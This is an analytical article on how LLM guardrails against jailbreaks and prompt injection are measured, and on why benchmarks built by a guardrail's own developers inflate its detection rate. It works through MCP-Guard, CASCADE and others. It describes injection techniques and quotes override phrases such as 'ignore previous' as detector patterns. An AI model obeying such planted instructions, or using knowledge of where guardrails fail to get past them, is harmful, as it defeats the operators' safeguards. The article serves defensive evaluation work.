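# Benchmarks Built Alongside a Guardrail and the Bias in Its Reported Detection Rate

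## What a guardrail's detection rate measures

A guardrail is a filter that sits beside a large language model (LLM) and allows or blocks text. It is a separate program, so an operator can add or replace it without retraining the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes a guardrail as a function that takes the user's prompt, the model's response or some internal feature of the model and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal. Developers commonly summarize a guardrail's performance by its detection rate, the share of the attacks in a test set that it flags. Machine-learning papers also call this recall or the true-positive rate.

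### Kinds of guardrail, kinds of attack

The simplest guardrails match patterns. The guard for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, has a keyword engine that blocks slurs, personal data and known jailbreak strings. Pattern rules are fast, but rewording can defeat them, so the guard also runs classifiers, which are small models trained on labelled Polish examples to recognise harmful, erotic or aggressive text. The "harmful" classifier was trained on about 683,000 examples, and the other two on about 24,000 each.

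A probe reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. *GAVEL* (2026), which proposes rule-based monitoring of activations, notes that a probe can detect a forbidden concept whatever the wording, but that one trained on a broad hate-speech dataset will also flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures. Finally, a second LLM can act as a judge, given a policy in plain language and a text to screen. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), the judge receives only the user's message when checking for a direct injection, but both the confidential system prompt and the response when checking for a leak. Some products stack several of these methods, as *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does with patterns, a classifier and a judge.

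The names for these attacks overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on what the model may output. In a harmless example, a homework tutor has instructions not to give away answers, and a pupil asks it to play an older brother who always does. In a direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions that compete with the more trusted ones from the application's designer. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose user tells it to ignore the directions above and output a silly sentence instead. An indirect prompt injection arrives through material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, someone could hide a line in a hotel's web page that tells any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple".

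OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, while IBM treats the two as different techniques. *Risk-certified prompt optimization* puts two datasets under the heading "prompt injection". One contains direct injections and jailbreaks in user messages, and the other contains instructions hidden in outside content. A detection rate for "prompt injection" can refer to either kind of test set.

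The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting LLM applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the latest version dates from 28 July 2026, according to Granados (2026). If a user asks what meetings they have tomorrow, the model can send a request through MCP to a calendar program and get the list back. The model reads both the tool's description and its output as text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in either.

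### The metrics, from one table of counts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guardrails on 79,331 prompts. The test covers harmful content in general rather than injections, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows the results per thousand prompts for Qwen Guard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. The counts add up to 1,001 because of rounding.

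| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 460 | 88 | 548 |
| Harmless prompts | 209 | 244 | 453 |

The detection rate uses only the first row: 460/548, or 84%. The false-positive rate uses only the second: 209/453, or 46%, is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail flags. Precision runs down the first column and gives the share of flags that are right, 460/669, or 69%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and detection rate $R$,

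$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which here comes to 76%.

A detection rate on its own is close to meaningless, since a filter that blocks everything scores 100%. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on equal numbers of web pages with and without hidden injections. Calculating from its accuracy and false-positive figures for HTML pages, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a detector, caught about 97.8% of the attacks, and BrowseSafe-Guard, which Chen and colleagues trained themselves, caught about 98.0%. But Haiku also flagged 66.9% of the clean pages, while BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 1.35%.

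Precision and F1 have a different weakness: they depend on how many harmless items the test set holds for each attack. More than half the prompts in the table are harmful, which is nothing like ordinary traffic. If the same two rates held where one message in a hundred is an attack, then 10,000 messages would produce some 4,600 flags, of which 84 would be right. Precision would fall from 69% to under 2% with no change to the guardrail. (The 46% is itself probably harsh. All the harmless prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets with automatic toxicity scores, and anything that scored 0.5 or less counted as harmless.)

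Most guardrails produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the guardrail blocks. That threshold and the two rates that result are the operating point. Qwen Guard gives one of three labels (safe, controversial, unsafe), so it has two operating points. The table counts "controversial" as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe instead, the detection rate dropped from 84% to 47% and precision rose to 89%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. This change moves the model from first to tenth in a ranking by detection rate.

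This gives a developer some choice in what to report. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 at both settings on seven English benchmarks for prompts, but its average uses the better setting for each benchmark, which the Qwen team discloses under the table. An operator can't do the same in use, because that would require switching settings according to which benchmark a user's message resembles. The largest model's average is 90.0 by this method, but it would be about 86 with either setting held fixed, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

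The usual way to compare guardrails without picking a threshold is the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless item, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For Qwen Guard, the two operating points above give an AUC of about 0.77. AUC is useful for research, but an operator still has to run the guardrail at one threshold and accept the detection and false-positive rates there.

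These numbers don't measure the chance that an attack succeeds, because the attacker has to get past both the guardrail and the model's own safety training. Wang and colleagues stress this and measure the two barriers separately. Some of the web injections in *BrowseSafe++* work on only a few percent of tasks when replayed word for word, so a detector gets credit for catching many attempts that the browsing agent would have ignored anyway.

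### An overall rate is a weighted average

Suppose the attacks in a test set fall into families, groups that work in the same way, such as role-play jailbreaks or instructions hidden in a document. Let $w_k$ be the share of the attacks that belong to family $k$, and $R_k$ the detection rate on that family. Then the overall detection rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k .$$

The shares $w_k$, which make up the attack mix, depend only on the test set. The rates $R_k$ depend on both the guardrail and the particular examples chosen for each family, so no term in the sum is a property of the guardrail alone.

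Some early guardrails measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks that append an unreadable string of characters. If such a guardrail caught all of those attacks and nothing else, its overall detection rate would equal their share of the test set, so whoever chose the mix of attacks would determine the rate.

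Real guardrails are less lopsided, but the effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Harsh and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from four datasets, which can stand in for families here. WildGuard is an older classifier with 7 billion parameters.

| Source dataset | Harmful prompts | Share | Qwen Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0.4% | 54.5% | 100.0% |
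| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 72.8% | 80.0% | 66.6% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 26.6% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Overall, actual shares | 43,393 | 100% | 84.0% | 73.8% |
| Overall, equal shares | | | 82.3% | 89.9% |

Qwen Guard leads WildGuard by ten points when each benchmark is weighted by its actual share of the harmful prompts, but WildGuard leads by almost eight when the benchmarks are weighted equally. Qwen Guard misses nearly half of StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, but this barely lowers its overall score because only one in 280 harmful prompts comes from StrongREJECT.

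Giving each dataset an equal share would also be arbitrary, with even less basis than the actual shares, which depend on how many prompts each dataset had left after filtering. An operator would want the mix that attackers will send next month, but nobody has it, so whoever builds a benchmark has to choose a mix. In the test set for leaked system prompts in *Risk-certified prompt optimization*, for instance, about 44% of the generated attacks are prompt extraction, 41% are hijacking, and the rest are attempts to override the system prompt, though other shares would have been just as defensible.

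The line between attack and non-attack is also a choice. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score above which a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts counts as harmful from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's detection rate rose from 71% to 92% on the same texts. The rate also depends on what counts as "detected". *GuardrailAgent* (2026) counts an attack as detected if the guardrail flags either the prompt or the response, which can only raise the figure compared with checking the prompt alone. It also reports the rate for each attack separately, so readers can weight the attacks differently.

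### Training, validation and test splits

Developers who train a guardrail divide their labelled data. The training split is for fitting the model, the validation split for choosing between versions and setting the threshold, and the test split for one final measurement. If the developer tunes on the test split, the final number stops being a fair estimate even for that data. For the prompt-injection guardrail in *Fence* (2026), a method for building small guardrails for particular applications, the validation split has 500 samples with the same distribution as the training data, and the test split has 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. (With 114 attacks, each miss costs 0.9 points of detection rate.)

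A held-out test split shows whether the guardrail learned something beyond the exact items it trained on, but it doesn't make the test items different in kind from the training items. If a developer shuffles one collection and cuts it in two, both halves share the same sources, the same mix of attacks, and any quirks in how the people or models behind the collection write attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard had 29,500 pairs of pages to learn from before it was tested on another 9,175 from the same collection, while Haiku 4.5 had only a prompt.

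### Why developers build their own test sets

Developers often can't leave the test set to somebody else because nobody else has made a suitable one. *ShieldNet* (2026) deals with MCP tools whose code is malicious but whose descriptions look harmless, and its guardrail monitors network traffic to detect them. Existing MCP benchmarks mostly tamper with the text that tools present to the model, so they weren't suitable for testing this guardrail. ShieldNet's developers therefore planted malicious code in tools and checked that its effects were visible in the traffic.

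Developers can also have data that outsiders cannot get. Of the 38,675 pairs in *BrowseSafe++*, 32,187 carry injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, kept the injections unchanged and rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page; most often it is an English instruction on a non-English page. A researcher inventing attacks might well not have thought of that. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar case at the security company Sangfor. Sangfor monitored live traffic from April to June 2026 and found threats that its own guardrail was missing, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests for help with gambling. A general benchmark from the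 year before would probably have contained neither.

Whether a request counts as an attack also depends on the operator's policy on what to forbid. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* identifies conflicting policies among guard models and safety datasets as a problem. A guardrail that applies its own policy perfectly will score badly on data labelled under a different one. The Qwen team wrote its policy down and labelled over 1.19 million training samples to match. In *Fence*, the people responsible for the application supply the first definition of an attack. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tests whether an assistant stays within its job, so a poem can be a violation. It would make little sense to lower such a guardrail's score because a public dataset labels poems as safe.

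Public datasets also have practical problems. *GuardNet* (2026) notes that real labelled attacks are scarce, licences often rule out commercial use, and a model may have seen the public test items during pre-training. These are good reasons to replace public datasets, but the paper's replacement was a private set of 50 LLM-written items, which is too few for fine comparisons.

The best argument, to my mind a stronger one than convenience, is what happens when developers publish the set.

 

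When a benchmark is public, rivals can run their own guardrails on it, and anyone can read its items and object to them. The Persona Guardrail team released PAGE, its benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages, for this purpose. The Qwen team published Qwen3GuardTest, a hand-labelled set built from reasoning models' traces and responses, alongside the Qwen3Guard models.

A co-developed benchmark is a test set that a guardrail's developers built themselves or that someone else built to accompany the guardrail. Such benchmarks are now common. BrowseSafe-Guard has *BrowseSafe++*, and *ToolSafe* (2026) introduces TS-Bench along with TS-Guard, a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls one step at a time. An independent benchmark is a test set whose attacks, labels and proportions were chosen without reference to the guardrail being tested. Many test sets fall in between. For example, the parts of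 TS-Bench are named after AgentHarm, ASB and AgentDojo, three agent benchmarks that other groups had made earlier.

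## How a benchmark comes to favour the guardrail it was built with

Suppose a team wants to protect an assistant that uses outside tools. The team lists the attacks it knows about, writes a detector for each, and then writes test items for the same attacks. The guardrail will probably score higher on this test set than on one that outsiders wrote. This bias has several sources, and even a careful, honest team can run into all of them.

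### One threat list for the detector and the test

If an attack never occurred to the team, the guardrail has no defence against it and the test set has no example of it, so the gap doesn't lower the reported detection rate. This matters more when threat lists differ widely, and those for MCP differ a good deal. Zhang et al. (2025) list 12 kinds of attack in their MCP Security Benchmark, including tools with clashing names and metadata that steers the model towards a particular tool. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) has 20 kinds but leaves out generic SQL injection (smuggling database commands into an input) because it isn't specific to MCP. MCP-AttackBench, the benchmark that accompanies MCP-Guard, does include SQL injection, and MCP-Guard has a detector for it. Either choice is reasonable, but that detector counts towards MCP-Guard's reported detection rate only if the benchmark includes SQL injection.

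A threat list also settles what counts as a single test item. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) deals with attacks in which every response from a tool looks valid but the conversation as a whole goes wrong. A guardrail that reads one text at a time can't see such an attack, and a benchmark made of single texts can't contain one. According to *TrustShiftProbe*, MCP-AttackBench has neither live servers nor attacks over several turns. (*TrustShiftProbe* is itself a benchmark and a defence from one team. It compares nine benchmarks on five features, and its own is the only one with all five.)

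A benchmark can favour its guardrail even when no training data is involved. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, describe a guardrail for public-service chatbots in Singapore that consists of a general-purpose LLM with a long prompt. The prompt includes instructions to strip away any fictional or academic framing before judging a request, and to accept workflow commands such as "format the table" however forceful they sound. Their private test set of 929 messages contains attacks framed as fiction or research, and harmless "traps" that consist of complex workflow instructions. The best LLM with this prompt reached an F1 of 87%, against 80% for the best specialised rival. The same LLMs did worse on this set with a jailbreak-detection prompt from OpenAI. One test set can't show whether the Singapore prompt is better in general or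 only better at the particular difficulties that its writers also put in the test.

When a team turns its list of attacks into a test set, it tends to include more examples of the attacks that the guardrail covers. A fixed pattern makes an attack easy both to write in bulk and to detect. A team can produce a thousand variations on "ignore your instructions" in an afternoon, whereas an attack that unfolds over several turns may need a running server and a day of work. The attacks that are easy to write then largely determine the overall detection rate.

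### Training and test items from the same source

If a team combines ten jailbreak templates with a hundred forbidden requests, it gets a thousand attacks from 110 pieces of text. A random 80/20 split puts every template and most requests in both the training and test sets. No test item is an exact copy of a training item, but a classifier that has memorised the ten templates can still classify every test item correctly.

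Using an LLM to write the attacks has a similar effect, because its writing tends to follow patterns. It may open its attacks with the same few phrases or keep them to a similar length. If people or other software supplied the harmless items, those patterns reveal which items are attacks. Such a pattern is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being what makes an item an attack. In the clearest case, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own guardrail in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* and found a test set in which the fixed wrapper around a text was enough to identify its label.

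A held-out split may even give false comfort here, because the developer can truthfully report that the guardrail never saw the test items.

### Easy harmless items lower the threshold

The harmless half of a test set can affect the detection rate, even though the rate is calculated only from attacks. Developers often choose the threshold by setting a limit on false positives, say 1%, and lowering the threshold until the false positive rate on the harmless items reaches that limit. Easier harmless items allow a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

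Suppose a guardrail's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for every kind of text. Attacks average 3, greetings and quiz questions average 0, and business messages such as "ignore the earlier invoice and use this one" average 1. If the benchmark's harmless items are greetings and quiz questions, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them and catches 75% of the attacks. If they are business messages, keeping the rate at 1% requires a threshold of 3.33, and the same guardrail catches only 37% of the same attacks.

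An operator who adopts the threshold of 2.33 and then receives business messages will still catch 75% of these attacks, but the false-positive rate will be about 9% instead of the advertised 1%. Many operators would then raise the threshold, which would lower the detection rate.

Public datasets have this weakness too. Le and colleagues complain that the harmless items in several popular ones are short greetings or factual questions, so a guardrail that only looks for words like "ignore" and "override" can score well. They picked their own harmless messages by hand from real chatbot traffic, and a widely available classifier from the company ProtectAI flagged about 17% of them (calculated from its precision and detection rate). It also caught only 40% of the attacks, but that is weaker evidence about the harmless items, because the attacks were also harder than usual.

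### Tuning, discarding and labelling

A developer who tries several versions of a guardrail on the test set and reports the best one gets a number that is partly luck. With 432 attacks and a true detection rate of 95%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The best of ten equally good versions would therefore score about 1.6 points too high on average, or less if the versions tend to miss the same attacks, as they usually will. The mix of attacks in the test set can change the rate much more. A developer who reads the missed attacks and adds a rule for each can also raise the measured rate to 100% without making the guardrail much better at detecting other attacks.

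Discarding items can do more damage than choosing between versions. Xing and colleagues removed 15% of the items for MCP-AttackBench as low quality, using a duplicate check, human review, an LLM filter and outlier detection. Removing duplicates makes a test fairer. Removing outliers is riskier, because an attack unlike all the others is just what a guardrail trained on the others is likely to miss. If a guardrail caught 94% of the items that a team kept but only half of a discarded 15%, its rate on the whole collection would be about 87%. (These rates are invented, and the MCP-Guard paper gives no reason to think that its discarded items were so hard.)

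When a team labels the items, it will naturally apply the policy it wrote for its guardrail. Under the rules that Le and colleagues gave their judge, "explain how phishing works" is an attack because the request shows no defensive purpose, while "explain how to identify phishing emails" is acceptable. Flagging the first request counts as a detection under those rules, but as a false positive under a policy that allows it. A guardrail scored on its developer's labels therefore never loses points for its policy, while a rival with a different policy loses points on every request where the two policies disagree.

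The bias gets worse if the developers let the guardrail, or the LLM underneath it, assign some of the labels, because its mistakes then count as correct. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since anyone who reruns the evaluation will get the same flawed number. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how a fully reproducible MCP security evaluation can still report an outcome that its own labels partly define.

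### MCP-Guard and MCP-AttackBench

MCP-Guard and its benchmark are a good example because Xing and colleagues published enough detail to check several of these mechanisms. The paper first appeared in August 2025. The abstract of the July 2026 version, published in the *Findings of the ACL*, has the same benchmark size (70,448 samples) and the same accuracy for the trained classifier (96.01%).

In the 2025 version, MCP-Guard's first stage consists of seven pattern detectors. The table lists them beside the benchmark's attack categories. The two rates come from separate tests in which each detector ran only on the kind of attack it targets, plus some harmless items. The paper doesn't list the false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from its accuracy, precision and detection rate.

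| Detector | Example of what it matches | Benchmark category | Attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important Tag | a tag with the word IMPORTANT | IMPORTANT tag | 40 | 100.0% | 0% |
| Sensitive File | "/etc/passwd" | Data exfiltration | 147 | 100.0% | 0% |
| SQL Injection | SQL operators | SQL injection | 128 | 96.7% | 4% |
| Shell Injection | "bash", "curl" | Command injection | 519 | 96.8% | 8% |
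| Shadow Hijack | "fake server" | Shadow hijack | 300 | 99.3% | 26% |
| Cross-Origin | "third-party-api" | Cross-origin | 628 | 99.0% | 13% |
| Prompt Injection | "ignore previous" | Prompt injection | 326 | | |
| None | | Puppet attack | 100 | | |
| None | | Tool-name spoofing | 88 | | |
| None | | Jailbreak | 68,172 | | |

Leaving jailbreaks aside, 92% of the attacks belong to a category with its own detector. Sometimes the wording matches too. The path of the Unix user account file, "/etc/passwd", is both a pattern in the Sensitive File Detector and the paper's example of what the exfiltration attacks target.

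The Shadow Hijack Detector is the oddest case. It looks for attacks in which a malicious tool is disguised as a legitimate one, and its published patterns are "spoofed call", "fake server" and "hidden invoke". A real attacker has no reason to call the server fake. The detector may have subtler patterns that the paper doesn't print, but a detection rate of 99.3% suggests that the benchmark's attacks and the detector's patterns share a vocabulary.

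On their separate tests, the six detectors with results catch 98.63% of the attacks on average. On a mixed set, the pattern stage as a whole catches 38.89%. Attacks that no pattern covers don't explain the entire drop. If the mixed set had the same proportions as the benchmark's 2,276 non-jailbreak attacks, these six detectors would catch about 76% of it at their separate rates, even if every other attack got through.

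Xing and colleagues mention another cause. Their first keyword settings flagged too many harmless items, so they refined the keywords, raised the matching threshold and evaluated the stage again on the validation set. The stage now flags only about 0.6% of harmless items, whereas the Shadow Hijack Detector alone flagged a quarter of those in its own test. The figures of 98.63% and 38.89% therefore differ in operating point as well as in attack mix. Here, tuning after seeing results lowered the detection rate. If the developers were looking at the validation items when they refined the keywords, the tuning may have inflated the stage's precision of 97.67%.

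Jailbreaks make up 97% of the benchmark. To make them, Xing and colleagues paired 1,837 instructions generated by GPT-4 with 38 templates from an earlier benchmark, GenTelBench. Of the 69,806 possible pairs, 68,172 passed the filters. Fewer than 1,900 pieces of text therefore account for nearly all of the benchmark, and each instruction appears about 37 times. A guardrail that recognised only the 38 templates would catch 97% of the attacks, even if it missed every other kind of attack.

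To their credit, Xing and colleagues test on a subset of 5,258 items (2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions) rather than on that mix. The subset's six named threat families don't include jailbreaks, so the 97% presumably doesn't apply to it. They train on 80% of the subset and measure on the other 20%, and MCP-Guard's published rates are consistent with a measurement set of 432 attacks and 621 harmless items. The phrase "over 70,000 samples" is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence supports the detection rate, which changes by 0.23 percentage points for each attack caught or missed.

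The benchmark was split into training and test data within each sub-type of attack, so every sub-type in the test data also appears in the training data. MCP-Guard's second stage is a classifier built on E5, a model that turns text into vectors. Before training on the benchmark, the classifier was right 65.37% of the time, not much better than the 59% it would get by calling everything harmless. Training raised this to 96.01%. The gain would look the same whether the classifier learned what makes a tool description malicious or how this collection phrases its attacks.

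Another of the paper's results counts against the more suspicious reading. GPT-4o-mini, with a short prompt and no training on the benchmark, caught 97.0% of the attacks by itself. A general-purpose LLM can therefore pick up whatever separates the attacks from the harmless items, so the benchmark may be easy for detectors in general rather than for MCP-Guard in particular.

Xing and colleagues also ran three rival guardrails, each using GPT-4o-mini as its LLM, as did the full version of MCP-Guard in this table. The false-positive rates are again calculated from the published figures because, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out, the paper doesn't report them.

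| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, all three stages | 99.5% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 97.0% | 5.8% |
| MCP-Scan | 85.7% | 0.2% |
| SafeMCP | 98.1% | 34% |
| MCP-Shield | 93.5% | 74% |

MCP-Guard clearly beats SafeMCP and MCP-Shield on this set, with more detections and far fewer false positives. The comparison with MCP-Scan is less clear, and an operator could sensibly prefer either tool. MCP-Scan misses 62 attacks and flags one harmless description, while MCP-Guard misses 2 attacks and flags 40 harmless descriptions. If one tool description in a hundred were malicious, roughly 84% of MCP-Scan's flags would be correct, against about 13% of MCP-Guard's. The 84% is very rough because it is based on a single false positive.

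Xing and colleagues also handled doubtful cases unevenly. They counted a rival's "suspicious" verdict as unsafe, which can only raise its detection rate and its false-positive rate. When MCP-Guard's own LLM gives an uncertain verdict, the system falls back on the classifier trained on the benchmark, and no rival had a component trained that way.

All of MCP-Guard's detection rates in the paper come from MCP-AttackBench, and the paper reports no rerun by an outside team. There is good evidence of two conditions that could bias these rates, the matching categories and the shared training source, but no measurement of how large any bias is. MCP-Guard might do nearly as well on attacks that someone else collected.

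### How much of a gap comes from the attack mix

If someone does test the guardrail on an independent benchmark, the detection rate will usually be lower, and it helps to know why. As before, $w_k$ and $R_k$ are the share and the detection rate of attack family $k$, here in the developer's own benchmark. Let $v_k$ and $S_k$ be their counterparts in the independent benchmark. The gap between the two overall rates is

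$$G = \sum_k w_k R_k - \sum_k v_k S_k .$$

Now consider the rate that the guardrail would get if the developer's own items appeared in the independent proportions, $\sum_k v_k R_k$. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back gives

$$G = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_k - v_k) R_k}_{\text{mix effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_k v_k (R_k - S_k)}_{\text{within-family effect}} .$$

The mix effect is the change in the detection rate when the proportions of the families change but the items stay the same. The within-family effect is the change when new items replace the old ones in the same proportions. In this invented example, the independent benchmark has newly written items, divided equally among four families.

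| Family | Own share | Own rate | Independent share | Independent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your instructions" | 70% | 98% | 25% | 90% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 25% | 95% | 25% | 80% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 4% | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Attacks over several turns | 1% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall | 100% | 94.25% | 100% | 57.5% |

The developer can truthfully report a detection rate of 94.25%. Weighting the developer's own four rates equally lowers it to 65.75%, so the mix effect is 28.5 points. Using fresh items lowers it further, to 57.5%, so the within-family effect is 8.25 points. The two effects add up to the gap of 36.75 points.

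More than three quarters of the gap in this example can be found without new attacks, because anyone with the developer's rates for each family could have calculated the 65.75%. To find the within-family effect, somebody has to write or collect new items.

We can also see which families produce the mix effect. The differences $w_k - v_k$ add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every $R_k$ leaves the total unchanged. If we subtract the equally weighted average of 65.75%, about half of the mix effect (14.5 points) comes from having too many attacks from the easiest family, and the rest comes from having too few from the two hard ones.

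The split isn't unique. Changing the items first and the proportions second gives

$$G = \sum_k (w_k - v_k) S_k + \sum_k w_k (R_k - S_k),$$

which in the example makes the mix effect 27.15 points and the within-family effect 9.6. The difference is small here, but whoever reports a split should say which version it is. If the developer's benchmark has no items at all from some family, $R_k$ doesn't exist for it and only this second version works, because there the missing rate has a weight of zero. That would be the situation for MCP-AttackBench and attacks over several turns.

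How attacks are grouped into families also affects how much of the drop in detection rate counts as a within-family effect and how much as a mix effect. Suppose that one family, "instructions hidden in documents", covers both visible text and white text on a white background, and that the independent benchmark has more of the white text. The resulting drop counts as a within-family effect. Splitting the family in two moves part of the drop to the mix effect.

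The effects of shared templates, discarded hard items and labels that favour the guardrail will mostly appear in the within-family effect. The bias from easy harmless items may not appear in either part. If both measurements use the developer's threshold, it is equally low in both, and the bias appears only as a higher false-positive rate on realistic harmless text.

Finally, changing the weights magnifies noise. In a test set of 1,000 attacks, a family with a 1% share has ten items. If the guardrail detects three of them, its rate for that family is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. This uncertainty moves the overall rate by half a point at most in the developer's mix. If the family's weight is raised to 25%, the same uncertainty alone gives the recalculated rate a range of about 12 points.

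## How to trace where the test items came from

Many of these problems leave traces in the test set, so anyone with a copy can look for them before writing new attacks. This search is called a provenance audit. An item's provenance is where it came from and any changes made to it. Developers often don't record this, but an auditor can usually reconstruct part of it from the text of the items.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) listed most of these problems among ten pitfalls before LLM guardrails existed. An audit can look for five of the pitfalls: sampling bias (data that doesn't represent the real problem), wrong labels, data snooping (test information that leaks into development), spurious correlations (accidental features that separate the classes), and biased parameter selection (settings chosen on the test data). The other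 five are weak baselines, unsuitable metrics, forgetting how rare attacks are, testing only in the laboratory, and ignoring attacks on the detector itself. The team reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) did the same for LLM security research, checking 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, so a developer who finds one in a test set has a common problem. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

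### The steps and their costs

The audit has seven steps. The costs are rough guesses for a test set of a few thousand items.

| Step | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List each source and its share | A few sources dominate, or labels follow somebody else's policy | An hour with good records, days without |
| 2. Separate original items from derived ones | Much of the set consists of templates or rewrites | An afternoon of sorting and reading |
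| 3. Find the parent of each derived item | How many independent items there are | A short script for templates, guesswork for paraphrases |
| 4. Count exact and near duplicates | Some texts count many times | Minutes for exact copies, longer for near ones |
| 5. Compare items with training and reference data | The guardrail has seen some of the answers | A script, but often only the developer has the data |
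| 6. Predict the label from format alone | A shortcut | A few hours and a simple classifier |
| 7. Record which data set the thresholds | The operating point is fitted to the test set | Nothing if somebody wrote it down |

An auditor can take all of these steps without rerunning the guardrail, but needs the guardrail's decision on every item to see whether a problem changes the detection rate.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published those decisions for CASCADE, the MCP guardrail that they built and then audited. CASCADE first checks the text against patterns, then turns it into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of 565 reference texts. It can also send doubtful cases to an LLM on the same machine. It then allows the request, refers it to a person or denies it. The test set has 5,000 records, of which 3,479 are attacks and 1,521 are harmless.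 Without the LLM, and with referrals counted as flags, CASCADE has a detection rate of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%. The figures below are for this version unless noted otherwise.

### Originals and copies

Most test sets have a field that names each item's source. The first step is to count the field's values, and the second is to read enough items to check whether the field is right. In the CASCADE test set, it labels most records "original", "transformed" or "synthetic", and the rest belong to a few small groups named after outside collections, the largest with 50 attacks. Of the 830 synthetic records, 826 consist of one fixed opening followed by a text from elsewhere in the set, although the label suggests that an LLM wrote them.

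Sorting the items alphabetically is an easy way to find such openings, because it puts items that begin alike next to each other. Sorting the reversed texts does the same for shared endings. In CASCADE, 3,281 records (65.6%) are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers. The wrapper for harmless texts resembles a short log that mentions a request to summarise some text, a tool that has gathered context, and then the "original request", which is the embedded text.

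To find the parents, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed the wrapper and searched for the remaining text among the 1,719 records without a wrapper, ignoring capitalization and spacing. This worked for 3,240 of the 3,281 wrapped records, even though the test set had no parent identifiers and the script that made the copies was gone. It wouldn't work for a test set that an LLM had paraphrased, because there is no fixed string to remove. In that case, an auditor could look for the most similar original but would have to check the matches by hand.

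Grouping every text with its copies gives 1,286 groups, the largest with eleven records, so the 5,000 records contain at most 1,286 independent items. If the guardrail treated all the records in each group alike, the margin of error would be about twice that for 5,000 independent records. The true margin is between these two, so the developers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single records.

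Labels can be traced too. CASCADE's came with the source collections, and nobody measured how closely annotators agreed on them. The developers randomly sampled eight texts that were labelled harmless and that the full pipeline had flagged but the pattern engine alone had not. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was a request for software that hijacks a vehicle's controls, so the guardrail had correctly flagged a mislabelled text. Reading eight texts takes ten minutes, but eight are far too few to estimate how common labelling errors are.

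### Duplicates

Two records are usually considered exact duplicates if their texts match after lowercasing and removing extra spaces. By this definition, 27% of CASCADE's records are surplus copies. Keeping one record per text lowers the detection rate only from 94.77% to 94.63% and raises the false-positive rate from 11.70% to 12.20%. Many wrapped records remain because a wrapped copy isn't identical to the original text.

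For near duplicates, the auditor has to choose a measure and a threshold. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity of two sets of words,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 if the texts use the same words and 0 if they share none. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) applies it to SecretBench, a dataset for detecting passwords and keys in source code. Two snippets count as near duplicates if their sets of names and literal values have a similarity above 0.8, and above 0.7 when repeated terms count separately. Of the 97,479 samples, 67,523 are exact duplicates, but these contain only 6,837 different texts. Another 8,472 are near duplicates. The "deduplicated" dataset has 36,793 samples, and the sum works out only if it keeps all the near duplicates, so it is worth asking what a developer means by the word.

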